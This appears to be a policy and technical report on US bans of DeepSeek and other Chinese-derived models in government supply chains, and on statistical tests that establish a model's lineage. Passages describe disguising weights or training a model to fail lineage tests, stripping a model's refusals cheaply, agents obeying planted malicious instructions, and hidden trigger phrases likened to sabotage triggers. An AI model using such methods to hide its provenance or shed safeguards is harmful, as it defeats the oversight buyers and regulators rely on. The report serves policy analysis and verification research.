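Section 1532 has a second, much wider category of "covered artificial intelligence companies". It includes companies on certain American government lists, companies domiciled in countries such as China and Russia, and companies under those countries' control. Zhipu belongs here because it is on the Entity List. Alibaba very likely does too, though its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands and a lawyer could dispute where it is domiciled. For this category, the Secretary only has to "consider" issuing guidance to remove AI that poses a risk, and contractors may use the AI until he issues it. On the text of section 1532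 alone, then, a contractor could keep using Alibaba's Qwen. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, combines the two categories and so makes the ban look much broader than it is.

The section covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by" DeepSeek and does not mention fine-tuning. The natural reading is that DeepSeek must have developed the successor too, so V4 would be a successor to V3 but an American company's fine-tune of V3 would not.

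That doesn't settle whether a contractor may use the fine-tune. If its engineers trained a low-rank adapter and kept it in a separate file, DeepSeek's original file is still on the machine, unchanged, and the contractor is clearly using it. If they merged the adapter into the weights, the new file behaves identically, but the contractor could claim to have developed it. A security rule should not depend on how someone saves a file, so the sensible interpretation is that both are covered, though Congress could have said so explicitly.

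Oddly, the wording also covers DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter fine-tune of Llama, because DeepSeek developed it, even though it started from Meta's weights. Freshfields expects that contractors, including those far down the supply chain, will have to certify that they comply and will risk a fraud case under the False Claims Act if they are wrong.

The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis, for counterterrorism and other operational military activities, and for "mission critical functions". These grounds cover nearly every use an army might have for a model.

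A separate provision covers the intelligence agencies. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems, including those that contractors run. The standards must include exceptions for national security purposes and research. The quoted wording closely resembles what Congress used in 2022 to ban TikTok from government phones, and it suits an app better than a model. An analyst who runs DeepSeek's weights on an agency server, behind the agency's own interface, is arguably not using the DeepSeek application.

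### The removal order for civilian agencies

The Department of Homeland Security went further down the supply chain, ordering civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, together with third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The department dated the order 24 July 2026 but published it only on 20 October. The order exempts the agencies' national security systems and their systems for the most restricted intelligence. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private companies and individuals remain free to use DeepSeek.

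Bot Mutiny quotes the order at length but does not define "DeepSeek implementations". Read narrowly, the phrase means products that call DeepSeek's online service or include its published weights. It could also cover a fine-tune, the case section 1532 leaves open. Read literally, it might even cover an accounting program with no AI in it, if a programmer wrote some of the code with help from a DeepSeek model. An agency could not find that out by examining the program.

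The table gives the most natural reading of each text.

| Use of DeepSeek | Section 1532 (defence) | Section 6604 (intelligence) | Homeland Security order (civilian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Its published weights on a government server | Covered | Doubtful | Covered |
| DeepSeek's fine-tune of Llama | Covered | Doubtful | Covered |
| Another company's fine-tune of DeepSeek | Unclear | Doubtful | Probably covered |
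| Another company's model trained on DeepSeek's outputs | Probably not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| Software written with DeepSeek's help | Covered if a contractor writes it for the Pentagon | Not covered | Unclear |

The order gave agencies 60 days from its "issuance" to ask for an exception. That period ended on 22 September if counted from July, four weeks before the order was published, but runs to 19 December if counted from publication. Agencies presumably received their copies in the summer, but a small software company that sells to them had no such warning.

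The reasons given for the order mostly concern DeepSeek's online service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities can demand access to them, and its app collects personal information and has security flaws. These concerns don't apply to weights on an American server with no connection to DeepSeek. The remaining reason is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Ordinary malware is fairly easy to rule out, because modern weight files hold only numbers and engineers can read the short code that comes with them. Harmful behavior trained into the numbers is much harder to find, and it could survive in a derivative.

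The order covers derivatives because of the risk for which the government has offered the least evidence. That isn't a reason to ignore the risk, but an agency deciding whether to ask for an exception would want to know more.

The order relies on a 2018 law that set up a council to assess risky suppliers. Homeland Security can act on the council's advice for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. The first order under this law, in September 2025, concerned the software company Acronis AG. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review said contractors were left to guess what counted as prohibited "use", even though Acronis is an ordinary software supplier whose products carry its name.

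### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The two House committees that published PLA purchasing records in November 2026 had mainly investigated American companies. Their three case studies show how hard it is for a buyer to know what it is running.

Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said publicly in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, but a guest who missed his remarks could not easily have told this from the assistant's answers.

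DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models for "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. A model running day and night on one chip rented at $2 an hour takes more than three months to reach that sum, so smaller uses could easily have been left out of the count. DoorDash thought it could replace most of the models almost immediately, though one that was part of a larger system might take up to six months.

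Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports the committees' point that spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely people use these models. An auditor looking for payments to Alibaba, as one might for payments to Huawei, would find none.

Anysphere's case is the closest to a military supply chain. Anysphere sells Cursor, a popular programming tool, and built Cursor's main model, Composer 2, on a base from Moonshot AI. Bot Mutiny reports that the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base. A defence contractor whose programmers used Cursor would have had a derivative of a Chinese model in its offices under an American name. The mandatory part of section 1532 would not have applied, because it covers DeepSeek but not Moonshot.

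In the part of their report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law. According to Prokerala, they also acknowledged that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

### An origin standard and a bill of materials

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees made twelve recommendations. They want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically. To help find these models, they propose an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where a model comes from.

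A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. Software companies began to take the idea seriously after December 2021, when researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a small, free component for keeping logs. Many organisations spent weeks working out which of their programs contained Log4j, but they could have searched for its name if they had kept a bill of materials for each program.

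For an AI model, a useful list would give the exact base model and its hash, every adapter or merged model and who made it, the data used for fine-tuning, and any compression. If someone discovered a fault in a particular Qwen release, a ministry could quickly find the affected systems. The list would work just as well for Llama, so it would also provide some of the traceability that Khlaaf and colleagues ask for. It couldn't provide all of it, because Alibaba and Meta don't publish their training data, so contractors can't list it.

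A list of a model's ancestors is also only the supplier's statement, and Anysphere could have left Moonshot off such a list. A buyer who has the weights can run a lineage test, but a buyer of an online service usually can't. Penalties for false statements would help with American suppliers, because they have contracts to lose.

### Whether origin predicts risk

There is some evidence that a model's ancestry affects its security, at least for DeepSeek. In September 2025, American government testers reported that software agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those using leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That November, the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code in 19% of ordinary tests, but in about 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system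 in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't claim that anyone had trained the model to do this on purpose, and it may be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line.

The Tibet result seems connected to where DeepSeek is based, and a buyer would be unlikely to look for it in a model from Texas. The difference in how readily the models followed planted instructions probably reflects how much effort each company put into security training. A Chinese company could close that gap, and an American company that neglected this training could have the same problem.

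Refusals of dangerous requests are an even poorer guide to a model's origin, because they depend on who trained it last. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees cite an experiment in which someone cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for about $4,400. The altered model is far more dangerous but still Chinese by descent.

Governments also have supply problems with developers at home. The Pentagon removed the American company Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over the company's limits on the use of its model Claude. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision under the same 2018 law that Homeland Security used against DeepSeek, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* explains that the government had ordered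 a six-month phase-out. Claude is a closed model, so the Pentagon could not simply keep a copy, as it could have with an open-weight model, even a Chinese one.

A government can therefore reasonably examine a model more closely because of its origin. Origin is easy to check when the supplier is honest, and a government that knows little else about a model may have to rely on it. But a government that used origin as its only test would accept a badly made American derivative and reject a Chinese one that an agency had examined for a year.

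A full ban would also keep agencies from using some of the strongest open-weight models. In the latest ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Agencies can buy access to stronger closed American models, but some of their work has to run on hardware cut off from the internet, which usually means open weights. The committees' proposal for an American open-weight programme is partly an admission of this.

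### How far down the chain a ban should run

How far a ban on DeepSeek should reach depends on its purpose. The Homeland Security order gives two reasons for its ban but applies a single rule to both. If the worry is that China will read government data, the ban can stop at DeepSeek's app and online service. If the worry is a hidden fault in the weights, the ban has to cover every derivative that keeps most of those weights, and perhaps models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

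Each further step is also harder to check. Fewer than 40% of the models on Hugging Face name a parent. If makers at every step named parents at a 40% rate, a buyer would have about a 6% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) of following a chain back through three of them. The true chance is probably higher, because some models have no parent to name and government suppliers have more reason than hobbyists to keep records. But the difficulty still grows quickly with each step. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) likewise describes third-party products as a major tracking problem.

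The government's own purchasing rules do not fully apply to subcontractors. The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, introduced a contract clause for language models on 19 October 2026, the day before the DeepSeek order appeared. Contractors must pass most of the clause on to subcontractors who develop or run a model that handles government data. But they do not have to pass on the terms about the origin or foreign control of open-source components and fully open models, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause has a separate definition for open-weight models, which have public parameters but no public training code or data, and most of Qwen fits this definition better than the open-source one. A subcontractor who wants to avoid questions still has an incentive to argue that Qwen is an open-source component.

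It would make more sense to demand the full list of ancestors for every derivative and to ban particular ancestors only where a failure could do serious damage. A model that sorts a museum's mail and one that recommends targets may both descend from DeepSeek, but only the museum can safely wait until someone finds a fault before acting.

### Other countries' derivatives

None of these measures affects what the PLA builds. Purchasing law works only on suppliers that want to sell to the US government, and the PLA is not one of them.

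The PLA has the same selfish reasons as the Pentagon to be careful. ChatBIT's makers built on a model whose weights American intelligence agencies could study to find inputs that would mislead it. That risk may be one reason the PLA now asks mostly for Chinese models, along with their quality and price. But if Beijing inspects its models thoroughly, it will keep the results secret, including from its neighbours.

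An army's own interests also give it reason to guard against only some of the dangers. It will want to know whether a planning tool leaks the army's secrets or breaks down in a crisis, but it has less reason to care whether the tool misidentifies civilians abroad. Khlaaf and colleagues cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often made choices that escalated a conflict, and an army that wants to look tough might not count that as a fault. The American rules also leave such judgements to the state using the model. The Secretary of Defense can waive section 1532 for military operations, and the Homeland Security order never applied to national security systems.

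## Can descent from a base model be proved?

A ban on models derived from DeepSeek can be enforced only if someone can tell which models those are. Applying Llama's licence to its derivatives, or warning users about a fault inherited from Qwen, also depends on knowing a model's origin. Most models on Hugging Face don't list a base model, and an army or contractor may have reason to lie about which one it used. Researchers have therefore developed lineage tests, which look for signs of descent in the models. The most reliable tests need the weights of both models. Others need only the suspected derivative's outputs, but they make more mistakes and can mistake a model that closely imitates another for one derived from it.

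### Testing for a shared random start

A developer who trains a model from scratch first sets its weights to random numbers, and anyone who later fine-tunes the model starts from the weights that training produced. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a test on this fact in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their null hypothesis, the assumption they try to disprove, is that two models began from separate random weights. Two models that did so count as independent even if their developers used the same design and the same text.

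Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, each with its own row of weights. The units have no natural order, so which one becomes number 12 depends on the random weights the model started with. If two models were trained independently, unit 12 of the first is not expected to resemble unit 12 of the second any more than it resembles unit 700 of the second. Fine-tuning a copy of a model leaves most units in their original positions.

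To get a p-value, an examiner measures how similar the two models are, then renumbers the units of one at random and measures again, T times in all. If the models are independent, the original numbering is just another random one and is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. If k of the renumbered copies are at least as similar as the original, then

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

With T = 99 and k = 0, p is 0.01, so two independent models would look this similar only once in a hundred tries. This probability is exact, and the examiner can rely on it without trusting the suspect model's maker. It assumes that the base developer's training treated all units alike, as standard methods do.

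Obtaining very small p-values would require an impractical number of renumberings, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version of the test. It pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. With five units, the chance that a random order puts them all in the right place is 1 in 120. A layer of the 7-billion-weight Llama has about 11,000 units, and the test combines the results from 32 layers.

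The researchers tried this on 21 public models with the same design as that Llama, which made 210 pairs, 69 of them related. For every related pair, the fast test gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. The related models included Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number Meta used to train Llama 2. By the earlier estimate, ChatBIT's fine-tuning came to about 0.015% of its base model's training, so its descent should be very easy to detect for anyone who had its weights.

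The test could also determine which Llama model ChatBIT came from. Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 with the first LLaMA and got p-values of 0.60 and 0.25 from two versions of the fast test, which is what unrelated models should give. They also tested the chat model Vicuna, which switched from the first LLaMA to Llama 2 between versions 1.1 and 1.5. Version 1.1 looked unrelated to Llama 2, and version 1.5 was clearly related to it.

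A match shows only that two models share an ancestor. Either one could be the parent, or both could be fine-tunes of a third. Release dates usually settle this. For example, the first LLaMA can't be derived from a Chinese military model that was built later. But if an army's model matched both Llama 2 and a public fine-tune of Llama 2, the p-values would not show which one the army had started from.

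The closest public precedent for testing a secret derivative is Miqu-70B. After someone posted the model online in January 2024, the French company Mistral acknowledged that it was an early model of its own, retrained from Llama 2, and that a customer's employee had leaked it. Zhu and colleagues used the weights to confirm the link to Llama 2, a test that outsiders could not have run before the leak.

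### Cheaper tests and merged models

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare weights in another way. In most language models each block expands its input into a wider layer and then shrinks it back, using two matrices, W_in and W_out. Their product, M = W_out W_in, is a square matrix with d rows. Training tends to build up the diagonal of M in every model, related or not, so they subtract the average of the diagonal:

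R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. The remainder, R, is specific to one model and its relatives. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between two models' R matrices. It is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The score separated related from unrelated models perfectly on two benchmarks of models that are tiny by current standards. One benchmark had 52 pairs of small networks, and the other had 45 pairs of language models of about 30 million weights. Among larger public models, Llama 2's official chat version scored 0.995 against its base, and the heavily retrained CodeLlama scored 0.336. None of seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004.

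The gap between the scores, 0.336 and 0.0004, is enormous, but the formal guarantee is weaker than that of Zhu and colleagues. Thakur and Khoury count a suspect as related if it scores higher than every unrelated model in a comparison set. With n models in the set, the chance of a false match is guaranteed to be at most 1 in (n + 1), which is only 1 in 8 for seven models. The real risk is surely far lower with scores this far apart, but a lawyer for the accused would still cite the 1 in 8 figure.

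Both methods normally require each model in full. The modelDNA tool from Bin Adil and Aamir reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and checks it against 37 base models in about two minutes. In a trial on 13 documented descendants, it named the right parent every time and matched none of 107 wrong pairings. It also works on compressed copies. A copy of Mistral-7B at under five bits per weight scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can still miss real descendants, including one whose maker had openly changed the base model's design.

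The tool is designed to avoid false accusations, which its makers consider worse than missed matches. It reports a firm match only at an estimated probability of 0.9 or more. Between 0.5 and 0.9, it labels the evidence suggestive. A ministry screening its suppliers might prefer a lower threshold, since it could ask the contractor about a suspected match.

Bin Adil and Aamir can often recover the recipe of a merged model as well. Merging is mostly addition, so each weight in the merged model is close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. Take an invented base with just two weights, 1.00 and 2.00. One fine-tune changes them to 1.10 and 2.00, another to 1.00 and 2.20, and the merged model has 1.07 and 2.06. Subtract the base from all three:

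(0.07, 0.06) = 0.7 × (0.10, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 0.20)

The merge is therefore 70% of the first fine-tune and 30% of the second. Real models have billions of weights and some noise, so the tool finds the best fit over a large sample. The maker of the model Monarch-7B had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated them at 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

The tool's user has to supply a list of possible parents, and an incomplete list can produce a wrong result. When Bin Adil and Aamir supplied a model's grandparents but left out its real parent, the fit gave one grandparent a 44% share. Even a correct recipe showing that an army's model is 30% a certain Qwen fine-tune by weight would not show whether the model inherited a fault from that fine-tune.

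### Heavy retraining and deliberate disguise

Some tests compare two models' internal activity as they process the same text. These tests can compare models of different shapes, which many direct comparisons of weights cannot do. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tried six tests on 56 models from seven families. All six counted a score of 0.5 or more as a match.

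| Test | What it compares | Related pairs it matched | Unrelated pairs it cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights directly | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Products of weight matrices | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal response to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Which words the model attends to | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | How activity changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

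REEF matched every pair tested, including all the unrelated ones. Part of the problem was statistical. With 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, REEF's similarity measure gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. Correcting the formula lowered that to 0.001, but unrelated language models still averaged 0.69. Models that learn from similar text probably organise it in similar ways, whoever trained them.

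TrFP is the researchers' own test, and the shared cut-off suits some of the other tests badly. AttnDiff averaged 0.988 for related pairs and 0.751 for unrelated pairs, so a higher cut-off might have separated them much better. The cut-off also makes PCS, which compares weights directly, look weaker than it is. Llemma scored only 0.508 against Llama 2 on PCS, barely a match, but unrelated pairs averaged 0.034, so the score is strong evidence that the two models are related.

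Heavy retraining is therefore manageable, at least up to the amount Llemma received. Some tests work less well when large parts of a model are removed. PCS scores fell below 0.03 for versions of Llama 2 cut down to 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, while TrFP scores stayed above 0.88.

Deliberate disguise is a more serious problem, because someone can alter a model's weights without changing its behaviour, and the exact p-values of Zhu and colleagues then no longer hold. They developed a more robust test that matches units by their activity and also works across different designs. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its results were distributed much like true p-values, though without a mathematical guarantee, and it still distinguished every related pair. It also recognised a Llama 2 descendant whichever one of its 32 layers they replaced with a newly trained substitute. Thakur and Khoury's score was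 also unaffected by the disguises they tried.

A determined maker could go further and train a model specifically to fail a known test. When Thakur and Khoury did this to a small network, it lost 1.5% of its performance by the time its score fell to the level of unrelated models, and 12% by the time the score was reliably below that level. Tang and colleagues attacked their own test on two larger models. They easily lowered the score when the attacker knew which texts the examiner would use, but it stayed above the cut-off when those texts were secret. Their attack ran for only 1,000 training steps, and an army could run many more. Bin Adil and Aamir also cite published attacks that beat tests previously thought robust.

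A match is much stronger evidence than a failure to match. If an army's model matches Llama on a sound test of the weights, it almost certainly shares an ancestor with Llama. If it doesn't match, the army may have trained it from scratch or worked hard to hide where it came from. Most contractors would have little reason to do this, but an army breaking a treaty might.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) point out in *SELF* that an accuser can also cheat when a test depends on chosen inputs, by searching for inputs that make two unrelated models look alike. Their own method uses only the weights, so the accuser has no inputs to choose. They also argue that proof fit for a court requires a trusted examiner with temporary access to both sets of weights. Two rival governments would have trouble agreeing on that examiner, and each would suspect the other of choosing inputs that favored its own case.

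Researchers also disagree about what counts as a related model. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) look for groups of units that are active together, and they present their method's ability to link Qwen's 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions as a strength. But Alibaba may well have trained those two from separate random starts, in which case neither model's weights derive from the other's. Tang and colleagues class the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 as unrelated. Anyone writing a rule for "descendants of Qwen" would have to choose between these definitions before any testing began.

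### Testing through answers alone

An examiner with black-box access can see only the suspect model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually still answers much like its parent. The test sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect, the alleged parent and unrelated control models. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly any model would finish the same way. It then counts how often the first token of the suspect's answer matches that of each other model.

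Suppose an examiner sends 1,000 prompts, and an invented suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 62% of them and with the closest control on 50%. The average of the two rates is 0.56, and the standard test for a difference between two proportions gives

z = (0.62 − 0.50) / √(0.56 × 0.44 × 2/1000) ≈ 5.4

If the suspect really agreed equally often with both, a lead this large would occur about three times in 100 million. The alleged parent has to beat every control this way, and the researchers tighten the thresholds to account for the number of comparisons.

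The formula assumes that the two percentages come from separate sets of prompts, but here both come from the same 1,000. Only the prompts on which the suspect agrees with exactly one of the two models say anything about which it resembles more. Suppose it agrees with the parent alone on 180 prompts and with the control alone on 60. The percentages are still 62 and 50, but the proper calculation for paired results gives

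z = (180 − 60) / √(180 + 60) ≈ 7.7

With 500 and 380 such prompts, the percentages would again be the same, but z would be only about 4. Depending on the overlap, the same two percentages can give any z from roughly 4 to 11. The result clearly favors the parent either way here, but in a closer case the choice of formula could change the conclusion.

The prompts must also be independent of each other. If the 1,000 prompts were 100 questions in ten wordings each, and the wording never affected the result, the examiner would have only 100 pieces of evidence. The first calculation would then give a z of about 1.7, and chance alone would produce a z at least that high about 4% of the time. Nikolić and colleagues avoid this by drawing each prompt separately at random.

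With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80% to 90% of the real descendants across two collections totaling more than 600 models, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. More prompts found more descendants but also produced more false matches, because even a trivial resemblance becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. With 50,000 prompts, agreement rates of 51.5% and 50% would give a z-score of about 4.7, but similar training data could easily cause a difference that small.

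The choice of controls matters just as much. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of the reported matches were correct in the more varied of the two collections. The tested models were also small, with at most 4 billion weights, and the researchers mainly considered makers who weren't trying to evade the test. To show why such testing is needed, they cite reports that an army had used Llama 3.1. They probably mean ChatBIT, which is built on a much older Llama and has about three times as many weights as the largest model they tested.

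Comparisons of output also call for caution. Zhu and colleagues found that, on one measure, CodeLlama differed more from Llama 2, its base model, than the unrelated first LLaMA did. Retraining a model for a new job can change its answers a great deal while leaving clear traces of its base model in its weights.

A developer can make black-box testing easier by preparing for it before release. It might train the model to answer a secret nonsense phrase with a particular word, then try the phrase on suspected derivatives later. This does nothing for models already released, and further training may erase the response. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of marks planted in image models, none of which reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning. Armies would also have good reason to avoid a model with such a mark, because a hidden trigger for sabotage works in much the same way.

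### Why distillation breaks the chain

A model distilled from scratch has its own random initial weights, so the null hypothesis of Zhu and colleagues is true and a correct test should find no relationship. In Thakur and Khoury's trials, distilled models scored an average of 0.002 against their teachers, compared with 0.003 for unrelated models. Distillation made the students agree with their teachers more often but left no trace of the teachers' weights.

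Better tests cannot change this, because the weights contain nothing for them to find. The maker could truthfully deny that the model descends from the original.

An engineer can get around a weight-based rule without the expense of distilling a large general model from scratch, by fine-tuning a different base model on the answers of the model that carries the unwanted obligations. The existing base is needed because a small set of answers can't train a new model from nothing. ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogues, for example, would be nowhere near enough to teach one Chinese. DeepSeek did something similar, for other reasons, when it fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on outputs from R1. A lineage test on the result should identify Llama but not R1. An army could likewise train a permissively licensed Qwen model on answers from Llama and owe Meta nothing under a weight-based rule. The 2026 review of Chinese military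 papers suggests that the PLA's researchers already know these methods well.

Tang and colleagues count distilled models as relatives of the family they belong to, which seems to contradict the other papers. They probably mean models like DeepSeek's distilled ones, whose makers started from existing weights. Such a model descends from the base model that supplied those weights, not from the teacher model whose outputs it was trained on.

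Lawmakers could extend the duty to models trained on another's outputs, as Meta's naming rule for Llama 4 does. Enforcing it would require evidence of what the maker trained on. A black-box test might show a resemblance, but a model can also come to resemble a rival through training on web text. Records of millions of queries from one customer would be better evidence, but only the company that ran the teacher model would have them, and only if the customer had used its online service. Someone who downloads an open-weight teacher can generate the answers privately.

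### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group measured how widely the attention weights varied within each layer and compared how this spread changed from the first layer to the last in the two models. The correlation was 0.927. Unrelated pairs of models usually had correlations between about 0.3 and 0.7, and related pairs above 0.9.

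Huawei denied the claim. Its research laboratory said that it had developed and trained the model itself, and that some of the code drew on other companies' open-source work, as the licences allowed. The group's analysis later disappeared from the site where the group had posted it. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

The evidence was suggestive but fairly weak. The curve reduces billions of weights to one number per layer, so the comparison used only a few dozen points. Two curves that both tend to rise with depth will also correlate to some extent even if the models are unrelated. The ranges for related and unrelated pairs came from the accusers themselves. The two models also have different designs, which rules out the simplest comparisons of individual weights.

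Huawei published Pangu's weights, so a neutral laboratory could still run one of the newer tests that work across different model designs. Until someone does, the accusation remains unproven. Huawei could probably settle it faster by showing its training records, though no rule requires it to.

### South Korea's national model programme

South Korea launched a national programme in June 2025 to build its own models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government chose five teams and planned to drop the weaker ones in stages. Teams had to develop their models independently, so they could lose state support if they used someone else's trained weights.

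At the start of January 2026 the head of a rival start-up, Sionic AI, accused one of the five, Upstage, of deriving its model from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. His main evidence was a very high similarity between certain small sets of weights that rescale the signals inside each layer. These weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so they look alike in almost any two models. Take three of them from each of two invented models:

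(0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0)

Their cosine similarity is 0.987, but this is poor evidence of descent because it mostly reflects that both models' weights are close to 1. Wherever one model's weight is above 1, the other's is below it, so subtracting 1 from every weight changes the similarity to −1, the lowest possible value. For much the same reason, Thakur and Khoury's score removes the diagonal that all models share.

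Upstage answered within days by showing its training logs and intermediate copies of the model at a public session, and the accuser apologised. A model trained from scratch starts by producing nonsense and improves gradually, and a record of that progress is hard to fake at short notice.

Outsiders found that the image-processing part of a model from Naver, the country's largest internet company, closely matched one from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver acknowledged using Qwen's component but said that the core language model was its own work. The science ministry still decided that Naver had not met the requirement for independence and removed it from the programme that month. A second team, from the games company NC, left in the same round because of its scores.

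Weight comparison produced one false accusation and one correct one within a few days. Upstage's records disproved the first, and Naver confirmed the second. Both companies were in South Korea and depended on the goodwill of the ministry that was judging them. The Naver case also depended on whether a model with one borrowed part counts as a derivative, which no test can settle. The method developed by Zhu and colleagues can identify which layers two models share, but a government still has to decide how many shared layers are acceptable.

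The ministry added a start-up called Motif to the programme and then dropped it in August despite strong results, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that two of the three remaining teams are due to become finalists in February. *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다* (남, 2026) lists defence among the fields where former participants are expanding, so the ancestry of a civilian model could matter to the South Korean army too.

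### What each kind of access can show

Outsiders normally can't copy a secret military model's weights or send it 3,000 prompts, because an army that runs a derivative on a closed network has no reason to give a foreign laboratory access. An insider might still leak the weights, as happened with Miqu, or an enemy might recover them from a captured drone if its computer stored them without encryption. Whoever obtained them could probably identify a well-known base model within hours, even from a compressed copy. But a treaty couldn't rely on leaks or captures, and a state that had obtained a rival's model by spying might prefer to keep quiet about it.

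The army could also agree to a test, perhaps one that runs inside secure hardware and reveals only the result. Without a leak, a capture or such an agreement, outsiders are limited to what the last row of the table describes.

| Access to the suspect | What an examiner can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training records | Whether the maker trained it from scratch, and usually which base it used if not | Whether the records are complete and genuine |
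| Weights only | A shared ancestor, with a tiny chance of error; often the proportions of a merge | Which model came first; whether a disguise explains a failure to match; any distillation |
| Answers only | That it resembles one base model more than the controls | Whether the resemblance comes from descent, distillation or similar training data |
| The file's hash only | Whether it is an exact copy of a published file | Everything about its ancestry if the hash doesn't match |
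| Papers, tenders and official statements | Which base model someone named | Whether the name is right, and whether the model in use is the one described |

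## What a check of the base model says about a military derivative

Suppose an inspector knows for certain which base model an army used and has months to test it, but never sees the army's version. Some of the findings will probably hold for that version, but others will be almost worthless as evidence about it.

| Finding about the base | What follows for the derivative |
|---|---|
| It can do a task | The builder has that ability, in the original file if not in the derivative |
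| It can't do a task | Very little, because training or better tools may have added the ability |
| It refuses a request | Almost nothing, because removing refusals is cheap |
| It has a bias or hidden fault | The derivative may share it, but only a test of the derivative can confirm this |

### Abilities the inspector finds

In July 2026, two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

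Any army that has downloaded K3 has access to its hacking ability. If the army's engineers retrain the model to write supply reports, the new version may be worse at hacking, but they still have the original file. The test therefore measures what the army could do, which may differ from what a particular army system does.

An army can also keep trying. If K3 really succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is

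1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, though. It could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. On a well-run network, the failed attempts would probably set off an alarm.

### Abilities the inspector doesn't find

Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Anthropic tested both on 100 tasks that involved taking control of open-source programs. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 never took full control, while GLM-5.3 did so in 4% of the tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6%.

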